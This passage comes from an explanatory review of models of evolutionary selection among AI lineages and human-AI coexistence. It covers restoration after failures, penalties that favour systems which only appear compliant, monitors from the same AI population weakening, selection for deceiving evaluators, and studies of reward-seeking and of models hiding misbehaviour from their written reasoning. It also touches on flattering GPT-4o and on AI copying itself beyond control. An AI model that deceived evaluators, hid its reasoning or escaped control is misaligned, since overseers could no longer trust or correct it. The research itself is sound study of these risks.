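and setting the derivative to zero gives $f=0.5$.

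| Helpful share | Factor in an ordinary period | Factor in a failure | Plain average | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 0 | 1.35 | Dies out |
| 10% | 1.47 | 0.10 | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 0.50 | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| 75% | 1.28 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The wholly self-directed lineage has the highest arithmetic average growth but disappears at the first failure. A wholly helpful lineage survives every failure but grows so slowly between them that, after 100 periods with ten failures, a half-helpful lineage that started at the same size is about 39 times as large.

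The advantage shrinks if self-directed instances can restore themselves. If they can return to a tenth of their numbers without human help, the favoured helpful share falls from 50% to 40%. At 0.2 it is about 28%, at 0.3 about 11%, and at 0.36 or more it is zero. To see where the limit comes from, take a wholly self-directed lineage and move 1% of its activity to helping. This costs 0.2% of its growth in each of nine ordinary periods, or 1.8% in all. If its self-restoration factor is $h$, the move raises the number of survivors in a failure by $(1-h)/h$ per cent. The two balance at $h=1/2.8$, or about 0.36. (Lo and Zhao let helpful instances restore themselves as well. In their version, helpfulness disappears here once AI's own capacity for restoration reaches 56% of the human capacity, which comes to the same thing.)

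The mixture also depends on instances acting independently, so that some help while others do not. If every instance of a lineage does the same thing in a given period, the lineage cannot spread its risks, and selection favours either always helping or never helping. In the example, it favours never helping once self-restoration reaches about 0.13.

### How well people would have to choose

With imperfect judgement and some self-restoration, and no ordinary rewards, the favoured share is

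$$f^*=\frac{p}{c}-\frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1}-\frac{(1-p)\,h_A/h_H}{2s-1},$$

or zero if this is negative, or one if it exceeds one. Here $p$ is the chance of a failure, and $h_A$ and $h_H$ are the AI and human capacities for restoration. The middle term comes from help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake. In the example, 90% accuracy lowers the favoured share from 50% to about 39%, and 80% accuracy lowers it to 20%. Below about 74%, selection favours no helpfulness at all.

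The ceiling on the helpful share, $p/c$, may matter more. If failures occur once in fifty generations and helping costs 10%, restoration can't support a helpful share above 20%, and even that requires perfect accuracy and no self-restoration. To support any helpfulness, accuracy must be above about 86%, or, if accuracy is perfect, self-restoration capacity must be below about a fifth of the human capacity.

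The required failures would also have to be drastic, since any instance that nobody restores must either restore itself or vanish. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that there is no record of such events from which to estimate $p$. Ordinary outages do not qualify, because the operator restarts everything afterwards.

People sometimes bring back a withdrawn system, as with GPT-4o, but users' attachment to a system is a poor measure of how much good it does. The case also shows people choosing between whole models rather than instances, which could benefit people. Suppose that after a failure humans restored every copy of a model if at least 80% of its activity had been helpful, and otherwise none. In the example, selection would then favour a helpful share of 80%, because a lineage just below that threshold would die out and one above it would grow more slowly. Such a rule could secure more help than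 judging instances one at a time, provided people could measure the helpful share.

### How the dependence could end

A lineage can also protect itself. In the example, a helpful instance gives up 20% of its ordinary growth and receives full restoration in return. If backups and spare hardware gave the same protection for a smaller loss of growth, lineages that used them would win. Lo and Zhao find that selection favours helping until self-protection becomes the better option, then abruptly favours no helping at all. Better targeting and more generous restoration raise the threshold for this switch, but AI systems may themselves improve the technology that determines how many resources backups require.

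Growth in the number of AI systems has a similar effect, even if their technology does not improve. Suppose instances can restore 5% of their number by themselves, and human engineers can at first restore all the helpful ones. Once the AI population has grown elevenfold, the same engineers can restore only about 9% of them, and selection stops favouring systems that help humans. In this example, a wholly self-directed lineage still grows by about 7% a period without human support, so the change is permanent. The example assumes that engineers must restore each instance separately. However, a software patch can repair a million copies as easily as one, and Lo and Zhao treat restoration that way elsewhere in their paper.

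People might also stop choosing carefully. Finding out which systems have been helpful takes work, but the better behaviour that results benefits everyone, including people who did none of the work. Lo and Zhao treat careful choice as a heritable human trait that slightly slows population growth among those who have it. Selection removes the trait if everyone benefits equally. It can spread if careful people keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only if enough people have the trait to begin with. When too few do, no AI lineage gains by helping, so the careful minority gets no benefit to offset its slower growth and shrinks further.

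Selection among humans is too slow to matter for AI policy, but the same problem can arise without heredity. A customer can switch in an afternoon to a cheaper, less scrupulous AI system and leave others to reward good behaviour. In other areas, such as food safety, societies deal with this problem by paying inspectors out of taxes. Lo and Zhao accept that institutions could change their result, but they do not model any.

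### Penalties that reward appearances

Humans could instead restrict the systems they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare self-directed systems, compliant systems that help, systems that only appear to help, and systems that copy themselves outside human control. In their example, helping reduces growth by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, and evading control reduces it by 20%. Inspectors misjudge one honest case in ten. The table gives each type's growth factor relative to a self-directed system that nobody penalises.

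| Growth lost as a penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Appears compliant | Evades control | Fastest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Appears compliant |

Real compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Harsher penalties fail because inspectors sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake, while systems that only pretend to comply always pass. If the error rate were 5% instead of 10%, compliant systems would outgrow the pretenders even under the maximum penalty. But if pretending took fewer resources than helping, no penalty would favour real compliance.

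A 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, cited by Lo and Zhao, provides some evidence that pressure can produce concealment. When models were penalised for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning, strong pressure led them to hide it instead of giving it up. The experiment involved training within single models, so it shows that models that hide misbehaviour can arise, but not that they would win a competition between lineages.

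Controls that work may have little lasting effect after they end. Suppose helping reduces a lineage's reproduction by 5% per AI generation, and people support all systems alike once controls end. Over fifty AI generations, about one human generation, a fully helpful lineage falls to roughly 8% of its former size relative to a self-directed one. The decline can be much slower if people keep favouring helpful systems. In three simulations where they did, the average helpful share stayed at 87% or more during the first human generation after controls ended. The population typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to settle near its final share, which in one case was only 20%. Observers could therefore mistake a temporary effect of the controls for a stable arrangement.

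### Whether the help would be enough

Selection finds the share of helpfulness that is best for AI lineages, and people may need more. Lo and Zhao assume that each unit of helpful activity raises human population growth by $\beta_+$, that each unit of self-directed activity lowers it by $\beta_-$, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If AI's influence can grow without limit, human survival requires

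$$f>\frac{\beta_-}{\beta_++\beta_-}.$$

In the earlier example with 5% self-restoration, selection favours a helpful share of about 45% before growth dilutes human help. If a self-directed instance does as much harm as a helpful one does good, people need more than half of the instances to be helpful. The AI population can grow without people, so in the model humans dwindle towards zero even though nearly half of AI activity still goes to helping them.

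AI systems that cannot restore themselves at all are less dangerous. As the human population declines, people become less able to restart AI after failures, and the AI population collapses before it can wipe them out. In one simulation, humans then recover, the AI population grows with them, and its growth threatens them again. Complete dependence therefore gives people some protection even when it does not lead AI systems to help them enough, but people still suffer repeated disasters.

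Between these cases, the outcome can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with failures in a tenth of AI generations and AI systems that could partly restore themselves. A larger human population could do more to restore them, which favoured more helpful AI, and this helped the human population grow further. Within ten human generations, AI became helpful enough for lasting human population growth in 52% of the runs. The paper describes one run in which people flourished after five failures in the first human generation, and another in which they died away after only one. Frequent early failures slowed the growth of the AI population and gave the human population time to grow.

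Lo and Zhao tested how demanding the survival condition is by drawing 400,000 combinations of failure rates, resource requirements, accuracy and human needs from broad ranges, with no self-restoration and no ordinary rewards. Selection favoured enough helpfulness to meet the condition in 2.4% of them. The ranges are guesses, so this figure is not a probability of survival, but it suggests that restoration would have to be accurate, be needed often and require few resources to earn, all at the same time. Adding a reward worth 20% of ordinary growth raised the figure to 36%, so steady rewards for good behaviour look like a firmer basis for coexistence than rescue after disasters.

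### What the model leaves out

The model's strongest assumption may be that AI systems' self-directed activity always harms people. A data centre that competes with a town for electricity does harm them, but one in orbit might not. The model also describes human population growth with a single equation that leaves out wages, property and food. Counting people is a crude way to measure how well they live, because a population can grow while its members lose freedom or income.

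Lo and Zhao also list limits to their work. The model leaves out companies and assumes that AI systems cannot anticipate selection and deliberately change their behaviour. Many of the results assume that the AI population reaches its favoured mixture immediately, although the paper's simulations show that this may take many human generations. Nobody has yet tested the central mechanism on real AI systems or measured whether people restore or reward helpful systems accurately enough to change which ones spread. The thresholds are therefore best read as a list of quantities worth measuring.

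### Bargaining with a partner that needs people less

The model does not require AI systems to bargain, but in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) considers what they would concede if they did. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism. Mohseni argues that exchange alone would not sustain one between humans and AI, because a bargain guarantees each side only what it could get if talks broke down. For people, that may be worse than life before AI.

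Suppose an AI population that does not care about people can produce 70% as much without them as with them. Human cooperation is then worth 30% of its output, so it gains nothing by giving people more than 30% of the resources. If people need 40% to be as well off as they were before AI, no agreement can benefit both sides. Better technology reduces the share people need. If AI made resources ten times as productive in human hands, people would need only a tenth of the resources under the formula Mohseni uses. Exchange could then work until AI was 90% independent, provided that a tenth was also enough to sustain the human work on which AI relied. At full independence, no exchange can work, because anything left to people is a loss to the AI population.

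Humans may not benefit from this dependence even before then. An AI population that bargains hard needs to pay people only enough to keep them working. If several groups can supply the same labour or materials, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. The AIs might also depend only on the people who control the chip factories, and everyone else would then depend on how that group treated them.

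Mohseni also considers selection among AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Selfish variants, which leave people nothing, will spread unless their expected punishment is at least as large as the share that helpful variants leave to people. For example, if helpful variants leave people 10%, and monitors catch a fifth of selfish variants and confiscate 40% of their resources, selfish variants lose only 8% on average, so they spread. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, detection weakens as more of them become selfish. In this example, monitors that initially catch half of selfish variants can no longer stop the spread once selfish variants make up more than half of the population.

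Mohseni concedes that an AI population that wanted nothing people had could leave them as well off as before. The pessimistic conclusion applies to goals that always benefit from more land, energy and material. Selection gives some reason to expect such goals, because a lineage that stopped acquiring resources would decline relative to one that kept acquiring them.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) offers a more hopeful model, which describes the physical, psychological and social relations between humans and AI with coupled equations. In simulations, moderate governance produces stable coexistence with almost no domination. Too little or too much governance can lead to domination, stunted development, or an arrangement that locks in small benefits. But the equations assume that governance is stabilising, so these results are weak evidence that real governments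 could stabilise the relationship. Lo and Zhao point out that Chakraborty studies whether mutualism is stable, whereas they ask whether selection would preserve the behaviour that mutualism requires.

### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Some partners in nature have merged into a single organism. The cells of animals and plants, for example, descend from two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, and the other became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Biologists call such an event a major transition in individuality, in which parts that used to reproduce on their own come to reproduce as a whole, and selection then acts on the whole. If humans and AI merged in this way, neither could gain by outbreeding the other.

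Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposed a simple way for mutual dependence to begin. Society would require everyone to carry an AI device, and each child would receive one loaded with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Human-AI pairs would then vary, reproduce and pass on their joint traits. If some pairs raised more children than others, selection would favour AI that suited its human partner, and over time each would become less able to manage without the other.

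An experiment in the same paper shows how selection on pairs can protect a slower-growing partner. Researchers filled sixty small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria. The green bacteria grew faster. Every 48 hours, the researchers kept thirty wells and used each to start two new ones. When they picked the wells at random, the green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds, but both colours survived when they picked the wells with the most even mixture.

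The green bacteria could reach a new well only if the researchers chose their old one, but AI software could spread from device to device without waiting for anyone to have a child. Since AI generations are so much shorter than human ones, a variant that spread between families would soon outnumber variants passed down only within them. Humans and AI would share a reproductive fate only if something prevented this spread between families, which again requires control over copying.

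Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, adds two other routes. Permanent AI infrastructure that never reproduces could still change which people thrive, though this alone would not create a new individual. AI lineages that reproduce independently could also form partnerships with people, with the conflicts of interest that such partnerships bring. Companies might offer an early example. They compete but seldom reproduce. If an AI system held a company's routines and knowledge, however, somebody could copy the system to a new site and recruit new staff, and the new company would resemble its parent. Selection would then favour the combinations of business and AI that founded the most successors. Rainey expects such firms to hire and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

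This would leave people with much less independence. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports a suggestion by Rainey and his colleague Michael Hochberg that humans could become subcomponents of an entity coordinated by AI. In the version that the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes, people would provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information. Hochberg says there that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in many earlier transitions the parts also lost their autonomy and more stable forms of life resulted. The wholes did become more stable, but a person may reasonably care more about what happens to the parts. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* warns more bluntly that humans could end up like mitochondria,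 "relegated to an essential but subordinate role". Having invented AI would not protect them, because selection on the combined entity does not depend on which part came first.

People might keep some independence as insurance. Lo and Zhao apply their reasoning about failures to humans who could either maintain the ability to live without AI or rely on it completely. If AI fails badly in one in ten human generations, and maintaining independence reduces population growth by 30%, selection favours independence about a third of the time. As AI becomes more reliable, this share falls towards zero, and humans lose the capacity to restrain AI systems that misbehave.

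A joint individual need not have a single mind, so its human members might still think for themselves after losing control of how they lived and reproduced. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation would turn such a composite into one cognitive individual. Even if humans had an essential role, they could later lose it. Mohseni notes that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do a job it had needed them for. Horses and mules were essential to American farms until tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, and then most of their population disappeared.

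## Do AI systems have the heritable variation that selection needs?

Every argument so far assumes that AI lineages differ in ways their successors inherit. This assumption could fail in two ways. If all copies are identical, which of them leaves the most successors doesn't affect the population's traits. If developers design each new system from scratch, a successful system's traits may not pass to later ones. Both are plausible because developers copy some files exactly and replace much of a design between versions.

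### Exact copies

Engineers can make copying errors extremely rare. Bostrom suggests checking an upload against its original several times before running it. He also cites a proposal by Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, to encrypt the instructions a self-replicating machine uses to build its copies. Almost any random change to the encrypted instructions would make them meaningless, so a mutant machine would fail instead of spreading.

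Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, considers an error that could bypass the encryption. A robot arm fails to attach one carbon atom while building another arm, and the new arm then makes the same mistake. If the missing atom cut the time per copy from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, the faulty machines would need about 3,200 years of nonstop copying to double in number relative to the others. Real machines would run out of material long before that, and evolution could then continue only if many of them kept dying and freeing material for new ones.

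If a company runs a million copies of one model, the copies may fare very differently, but their successors inherit none of the differences. Preventing copying errors does not prevent all variation, however. Bostrom points out that new variants also arise when people combine modules from different minds, add new abilities, or learn and pick up new ideas. Stopping all of this would mean banning experimentation and social change, and he thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

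The simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues support him. The agents all shared the same weights and differed only in their written instructions, yet selection greatly changed their accuracy.

Bostrom suggests a partial safeguard against unwanted change. An upload about to modify herself could appoint an unmodified copy as overseer, with the power to reverse the change if it turned out badly. But this would not help if some members of the original population already wanted to multiply as fast as possible, since they could take over without any mutation. He therefore treats preventing new variants as only a supporting measure.

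Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, argues that heritable variation does not arise naturally among AI models, even when nobody tries to suppress it, because training pushes them towards the same optimum. The paper proposes randomly changing the parameters of a group of models. Each change makes a model worse at its present task, but one of the altered models may suit the next one. In tests on artificial prediction problems, the best model came from the altered group after about 80% of changes in conditions. When conditions stayed the same, the alterations only made the models worse.

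This fits commercial AI, which companies adapt to many uses, less well than it fits models that learn one task from the same data. Even models that converge on a task can differ in traits the task does not measure. For example, two programming assistants with equal test scores may differ in how readily they admit a mistake, and customers may prefer one of them for that reason.

### How much successors must inherit

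Perry Metzger had claimed that limited resources and competitors able to pass on their characteristics always create selection pressure. Yudkowsky replied by asking how much pressure. He argued that companies compete, go bankrupt and sometimes found new companies, but a new company's character depends largely on its own executives. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, the effects of selection can build up over only about that many generations before they fade.

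A small calculation shows how strict this limit is. Suppose that in every generation, selection shifts the average of some trait by an amount $S$, and that successors keep a fraction $h$ of their parents' total departure from a fixed baseline. The departure then approaches a ceiling:

$$D_{\max}=\frac{h}{1-h}\,S .$$

If successors keep half of a trait's accumulated change, selection can never move the trait further than a single generation's worth, however long the process lasts. If they keep 99%, it can move 99 times as far. With perfect inheritance there is no limit, and inheritance through DNA is close to perfect.

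Yudkowsky concludes that evolution can build complex adaptations only if replicators vary substantially in both their characteristics and how much they reproduce, and those characteristics stay correlated with reproduction. Inheritance must also be accurate over many generations, and new individuals must keep replacing a large part of the population. A fine-tuned model meets the inheritance condition better than one trained from scratch.

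He also compares how much information selection and design contribute. Choosing one of 16 candidates contributes at most four bits, or four yes-or-no answers. Bankruptcy likewise contributes only a few bits to a company's structure, while the people who designed the company contributed thousands. By this reasoning, choosing the best of 16 models could not by itself create an elaborate strategy for escaping control.

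However, selection can be dangerous without creating a new strategy. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined machines that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. A single mutation that disabled the circuit would start unlimited growth without any complex new structure. AI systems may be closer to this case, because training already gives them skills in persuasion and programming. Selection might only have to remove a restraint on how they use those skills.

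### Traits that move between lineages

Another commenter observed that companies copy each other's successful ideas without anything like biological reproduction. Such copying can spread a trait faster while weakening competition between lineages.

In the earlier example, a trait gives a 5% advantage and starts in 1% of a fixed pool of machines. By copying alone, it takes 94 generations to reach half the pool. If developers also add the trait to 5% of the systems that lack it in every generation, it takes only 11. The lineage that invented the trait then holds only about 1.5% of the pool, because other lineages acquired the trait before the inventing lineage could benefit much. Boudry and Friederich are therefore right that borrowing weakens selection between lineages, but it also makes the population change faster.

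Developers would presumably copy traits they want, and they could also copy others without noticing. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) analyses how a student model can acquire a trait from its teacher even when the training doesn't explicitly target that trait. If the two models' outputs and tokens are compatible, a weak bias in the teacher's outputs can influence the updates to the student's weights. The paper also tracks the running averages of past updates that training software keeps, which can carry a trait along with the weights. A company that used distillation to copy a rival's skill at mathematics might therefore inherit other traits too.

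### Why mutation can lower fitness

Fisher's theorem guarantees that average fitness never falls, but only if successors have exactly their parents' fitness. In the earlier example of two equally large AI lineages, which grow by factors of 1.1 and 1.2 per generation, selection alone raises average fitness slightly above its starting value of 1.15. But if failed redesigns make more than one in 24 of the faster systems' successors the slower type, average fitness falls immediately.

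At a failure rate of 5%, average fitness settles at 1.14, and the faster type makes up 40% of the population. At 10%, the faster type disappears. It still reproduces faster than its rival, but its successful copies multiply by only 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08, which is less than the rival's 1.1.

A fit design can therefore lose if its successors are fragile. Biologists call one form of this effect "survival of the flattest". They picture fitness as the height of a landscape, where each location is a possible design and mutation moves offspring a random distance from their parent. On a tall, narrow peak, most offspring fall off the edge. On a low, broad hill, most of them land somewhere almost as good. Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth factor of a population on a peak of height $f_{\max}$, which simplifies to

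$$\lambda=f_{\max}\Big(1+\tfrac{\nu}{2}-\sqrt{\nu+\tfrac{\nu^2}{4}}\Big)^{d/2},\qquad \nu=(\sigma/s)^2 .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of a mutation, $s$ is the width of the peak, and $d$ is the number of independent directions in which a design can change. Suppose the narrow peak has height 1 and $\nu=0.5$, which means a typical mutation is about 70% as large as the peak is wide. With ten directions, the bracket equals one half and the exponent is five, so the growth factor is 1/32, or about 3% of the height. Suppose the broad peak is only a tenth as high, with $\nu=0.01$. Its growth factor is about 61% of its height, or 0.061. The population on the low peak therefore has almost twice the growth factor per generation of the population on the high peak.

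Each additional direction gives mutations another way to do damage. With a single direction, the narrow peak keeps 71% of its height and wins easily, but the broad peak wins once there are eight. Experiments with viruses have confirmed that robust types can beat faster-growing ones when mutation is frequent.

Similarly, among AI models that customers fine-tune, a slightly weaker one that still worked after almost any change might leave more successors than a better one that often broke. But the formula assumes that mutations are random and equally likely in opposite directions. The changes a system makes when it designs its successors meet neither condition, so Harris uses a different model for self-designing AI.

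### A tree of programs

About $10^{2.4\ \text{trillion}}$ possible programs would fit in a terabyte of memory. Nearly all would crash or do nothing, and only a minuscule fraction of the rest would be AI systems that can design their own successors. Harris still expects there to be many such systems because the number of possible programs is so large. He represents their succession as an infinite tree in which each program branches to the successors it might design. No branch leads back to an earlier program, because the chance of designing the same one again is negligible.

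Program $m$ designs successor $n$ with probability $Q_{nm}$, which follows from how program $m$ works. People control only program $m$'s fitness $f_m$, the computing power its descendants receive, which they might base on test results or conversations with the system.

A program's own fitness says little about its long-run success, since its successors may be much better or worse. Harris therefore defines a *lineage exponent*. Start with one unit of program $n$, and let $Z_n(s)$ be the total size of its lineage after $s$ generations. If the limit exists, the exponent is

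$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s},$$

the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. Suppose one program has a growth factor of 1.3, but all its descendants have 1.05. Another has 1.1, as do its descendants. The first lineage is larger for four generations and smaller from the fifth onwards, because its exponent is only 1.05. A company that allocated computing power by present performance would have favoured it at the start.

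A child's exponent can never be higher than its parent's, because the parent's exponent already accounts for the best its descendants can do. When every exponent exists, selection gradually reduces the population share of any branch with a lower exponent than the original program towards zero, even if that branch is very large for a time.

None of this implies that fitness must rise. The simplest counterexample is a tree with no branches, in which each program designs exactly one successor. If their fitness runs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the average falls towards zero. Selection cannot prevent this, because each generation contains only one kind of program. Harris notes that an intelligent system might design a less fit successor as a temporary step towards a better design later.

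To guarantee improvement, something has to preserve what previous generations achieved. Harris considers two conditions, each of which involves a fixed minimum probability $\eta$:

- **Preservation.** Every program has at least probability $\eta$ of producing a successor as fit as itself.
- **Locking.** Every program has at least probability $\eta$ of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and from then on produces only exact copies of itself.

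The difference between preservation and locking is large. Suppose the best program has fitness 1.2, $\eta$ is 1%, and the other 99% of successors are useless. Under preservation, the population risks these losses in every generation, so its long-run growth factor can be as low as 1.2 × 0.01 = 0.012. Under locking, the 1% of locked copies multiply by 1.2 in every later generation without further losses, and they soon make up the whole population.

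If fitness has an upper limit, locking guarantees that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value. Less fit locked copies remain, but fitter ones outgrow them. The population eventually consists almost entirely of locked lineages. Exact copying therefore helps selection in the end, although on its own it would have left no variation to select from. A developer could come close to locking by keeping old versions running alongside their redesigned successors. Storing the old weights would not be enough, because the locked copies must keep reproducing.

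Without an upper limit on fitness, locking gives a weaker guarantee. New programs can be so much fitter than all earlier ones that they and their successors repeatedly outnumber the locked copies, even though most of those successors are useless. Average fitness can then become arbitrarily high while nearly all programs at a given moment have zero fitness. Even when fitness has an upper limit, convergence does not rule out disaster. If one bad program is enough to cause a catastrophe, a tiny remaining share of bad programs matters more than average fitness.

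### Selection for capability and deception

Selection could also reach the highest fitness and still produce systems that people do not want. When Harris treats fitness as the sum of real capability and skill at deceiving evaluators, he assumes that programs pass on the two traits independently, so deceptive and honest programs are equally likely to design capable successors. Under locking with bounded fitness, capability and deception then both converge to their highest reachable values, because any reachable level of one can occur with any reachable level of the other, and total fitness is highest only when both are at their maximum.

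Even a small benefit from deception therefore leads to as much rewarded deception as the programs can achieve, though it may take a long time. This result depends heavily on the assumption that capability and deception are independent. Real systems might have to divide a limited effort between them. For example, let a share $e$ of effort produce capability worth $\sqrt{e}$, and let the rest produce deception worth $\tfrac12\sqrt{1-e}$. Total fitness is highest when $e=0.8$, so selection favours spending a fifth of all effort on deception, and capability falls to 89% of what it would be if all effort went into it. If skill at deception were instead a by-product of capability, selection for capability alone would increase both.

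The objective tests Harris recommends would remove the reward for deceiving human judges, but programs might still score well without doing the task properly.

The model leaves out much that could matter. Its lineages cannot communicate, form alliances or adapt their designs to what people and rivals are doing. Programs cannot merge code or borrow parts of earlier systems, although AI developers do both. People in the model influence only which programs receive computing power, whereas engineers today also shape the designs.

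### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation

Random mutation is a slow source of useful variation. Lo and Zhao work out how much faster a population adapts when its members can learn, or can test several versions of themselves. In each generation of their model, individuals choose between two actions, only one of which allows them to reproduce. The same action succeeds for everybody. If action A succeeds with probability $p$ and a lineage's members choose it with probability $f$, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when $f=p$. A lineage that always chose A would die out the first time A failed. The growth that a lineage loses by choosing badly is

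$$R=p\ln\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f},$$

a quantity that information theorists use to measure the difference between two probability distributions.

For example, suppose A used to succeed half the time and now succeeds 90% of the time. A lineage that still chooses A half the time has $R\approx0.37$, so its typical growth factor is about 31% below that of the best-adapted lineage. Under Darwinian evolution, the best-adapted lineage takes about 38 generations to reach half the population if it starts as one in a million, and about 75 if it starts as one in a trillion. If that lineage is absent, the population never fully adapts.

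Lamarckian evolution, in which successors inherit what individuals have learned, does not depend on such luck. If learning closed half the remaining gap each generation, the lineage would choose A with probabilities of 70%, 80% and then 85%. After three generations, its growth factor would be about 1% below the best possible.

Under agent-directed evolution, testing more variants always speeds up adaptation, but with diminishing returns. At best, the gain in speed grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 10 variants to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. For hard problems, the gain approaches a fixed limit. Lo and Zhao find that testing more variants is worthwhile when testing takes few resources, the problem is easy, or learning is weak.

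AI lineages can thus produce useful variation when they need it and pass it on at once, which removes much of the doubt about whether they have enough. But learning can also remove variation. If every lineage quickly learns to choose A 90% of the time, selection between them can no longer act on that trait. Lineages would then compete on traits that still differed, such as how much they cost to run or how well they please the people who allocate computing power.

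### Selection within training

A process like selection also happens inside a single model during training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Different behaviours thus compete to appear in the model's future answers.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread in this way. Let $\pi$ be the fraction of answers that show a behaviour, and let $g$ be the difference in average score between answers with it and answers without it. The log-odds of the behaviour, $L=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, change at the rate

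$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on how the developers train the model. (This $\eta$ is unrelated to Harris's.) A companion equation predicts that reward rises in proportion to the spread of scores among the model's answers and stops when none is left, much as in Fisher's theorem. The researchers fitted the constant on one training run and used the reward equation to predict gains across 318. Predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79.

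Because of the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$, rarity slows a trait's spread much more under this kind of selection than under competition between lineages. A lineage with a 5% advantage takes 94 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half, and 142 if it starts from 0.1%. Under the training equation with a constant $g$, a behaviour that starts at 0.1% takes more than nine times as long to reach half as one that starts at 1%. Geodesic, a research group, describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. A model's tendencies before reinforcement learning may therefore strongly affect which traits become common.

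Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses the same problem more generally. It introduces a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training methods and models. If developers knew which pressure was responsible for an unwanted trait, they could change that part of the training instead of trying to suppress the trait afterwards.

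One trait of particular concern is reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what will score well and does it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by doing something its designers did not intend. A reward-seeking model might write an honest program only because it expects the grader to detect cheating. A model that simply wanted to do the task would write the same program and get the same score, so training on that task would favour neither motive.

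The motives could earn different amounts of reward across many tasks. A habit such as copying the format of a test helps only where the test has that format, while working out what the grader will reward helps on almost every task. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which diverse enough training makes reward-seeking dominant, even if it was very rare at first.

Experiments on real models suggest that reinforcement learning can favour reward-seeking but does not always do so. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and some other authority, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo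 a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this effect with Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find it.

This kind of selection differs from selection between lineages in several ways.

| | Within a training run | Between AI lineages |
|---|---|---|
| What competes | Behaviours of one model | Models, products or running systems |
| What makes a trait spread | A higher score from the grader | More copies, successors or computing power |
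| What carries the trait forward | Updates to the model's weights | Copied weights, code, data or instructions |
| Who sets the conditions | The developer who designs the training | Developers, customers, governments and rivals |

A trait can succeed in one process and fail in the other. For example, one version of GPT-4o got higher ratings from users because it flattered them, but the flattery also led OpenAI to withdraw it. A reward-seeking model also won't necessarily try to get itself copied, since it may aim only for a high score on its current task.

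Training affects competition between lineages mainly by supplying the variants. In the Price equation, the changes it makes to each new model belong to the mutation term. These changes can be large and push many lineages in the same direction at once, whereas random mutations tend to go in different directions. If most developers trained their models in ways that encouraged reward-seeking, buyers who wanted to avoid the trait might find no lineage without it.

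## What happens when programs compete for computing time in experiments

Researchers have watched small programs compete for computing time since about 1990. The programs reproduce quickly enough for an experiment to cover thousands of generations, and researchers can read the winners' code.

### Tierra and Avida

The ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a self-copying program of 80 instructions and released it into Tierra, a simulated computer with limited memory. Each program got turns on the processor. When memory filled up, Tierra deleted programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Random changes to the code produced variation among the programs. Ray rewarded nothing except copying.

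Shorter programs took less time to copy, so they spread. One of them, 45 instructions long, had lost its copying code and used its own processor time to run a neighbour's. These parasites could not take over, because they could not reproduce without hosts. Resistant hosts evolved, followed by hyperparasites, which diverted a parasite's processor time into copying themselves. Later programs could reproduce only beside others like themselves, and a 27-instruction cheater exploited them. Ray had not planned any of these types, but he had made parasitism possible by letting programs run each other's code.

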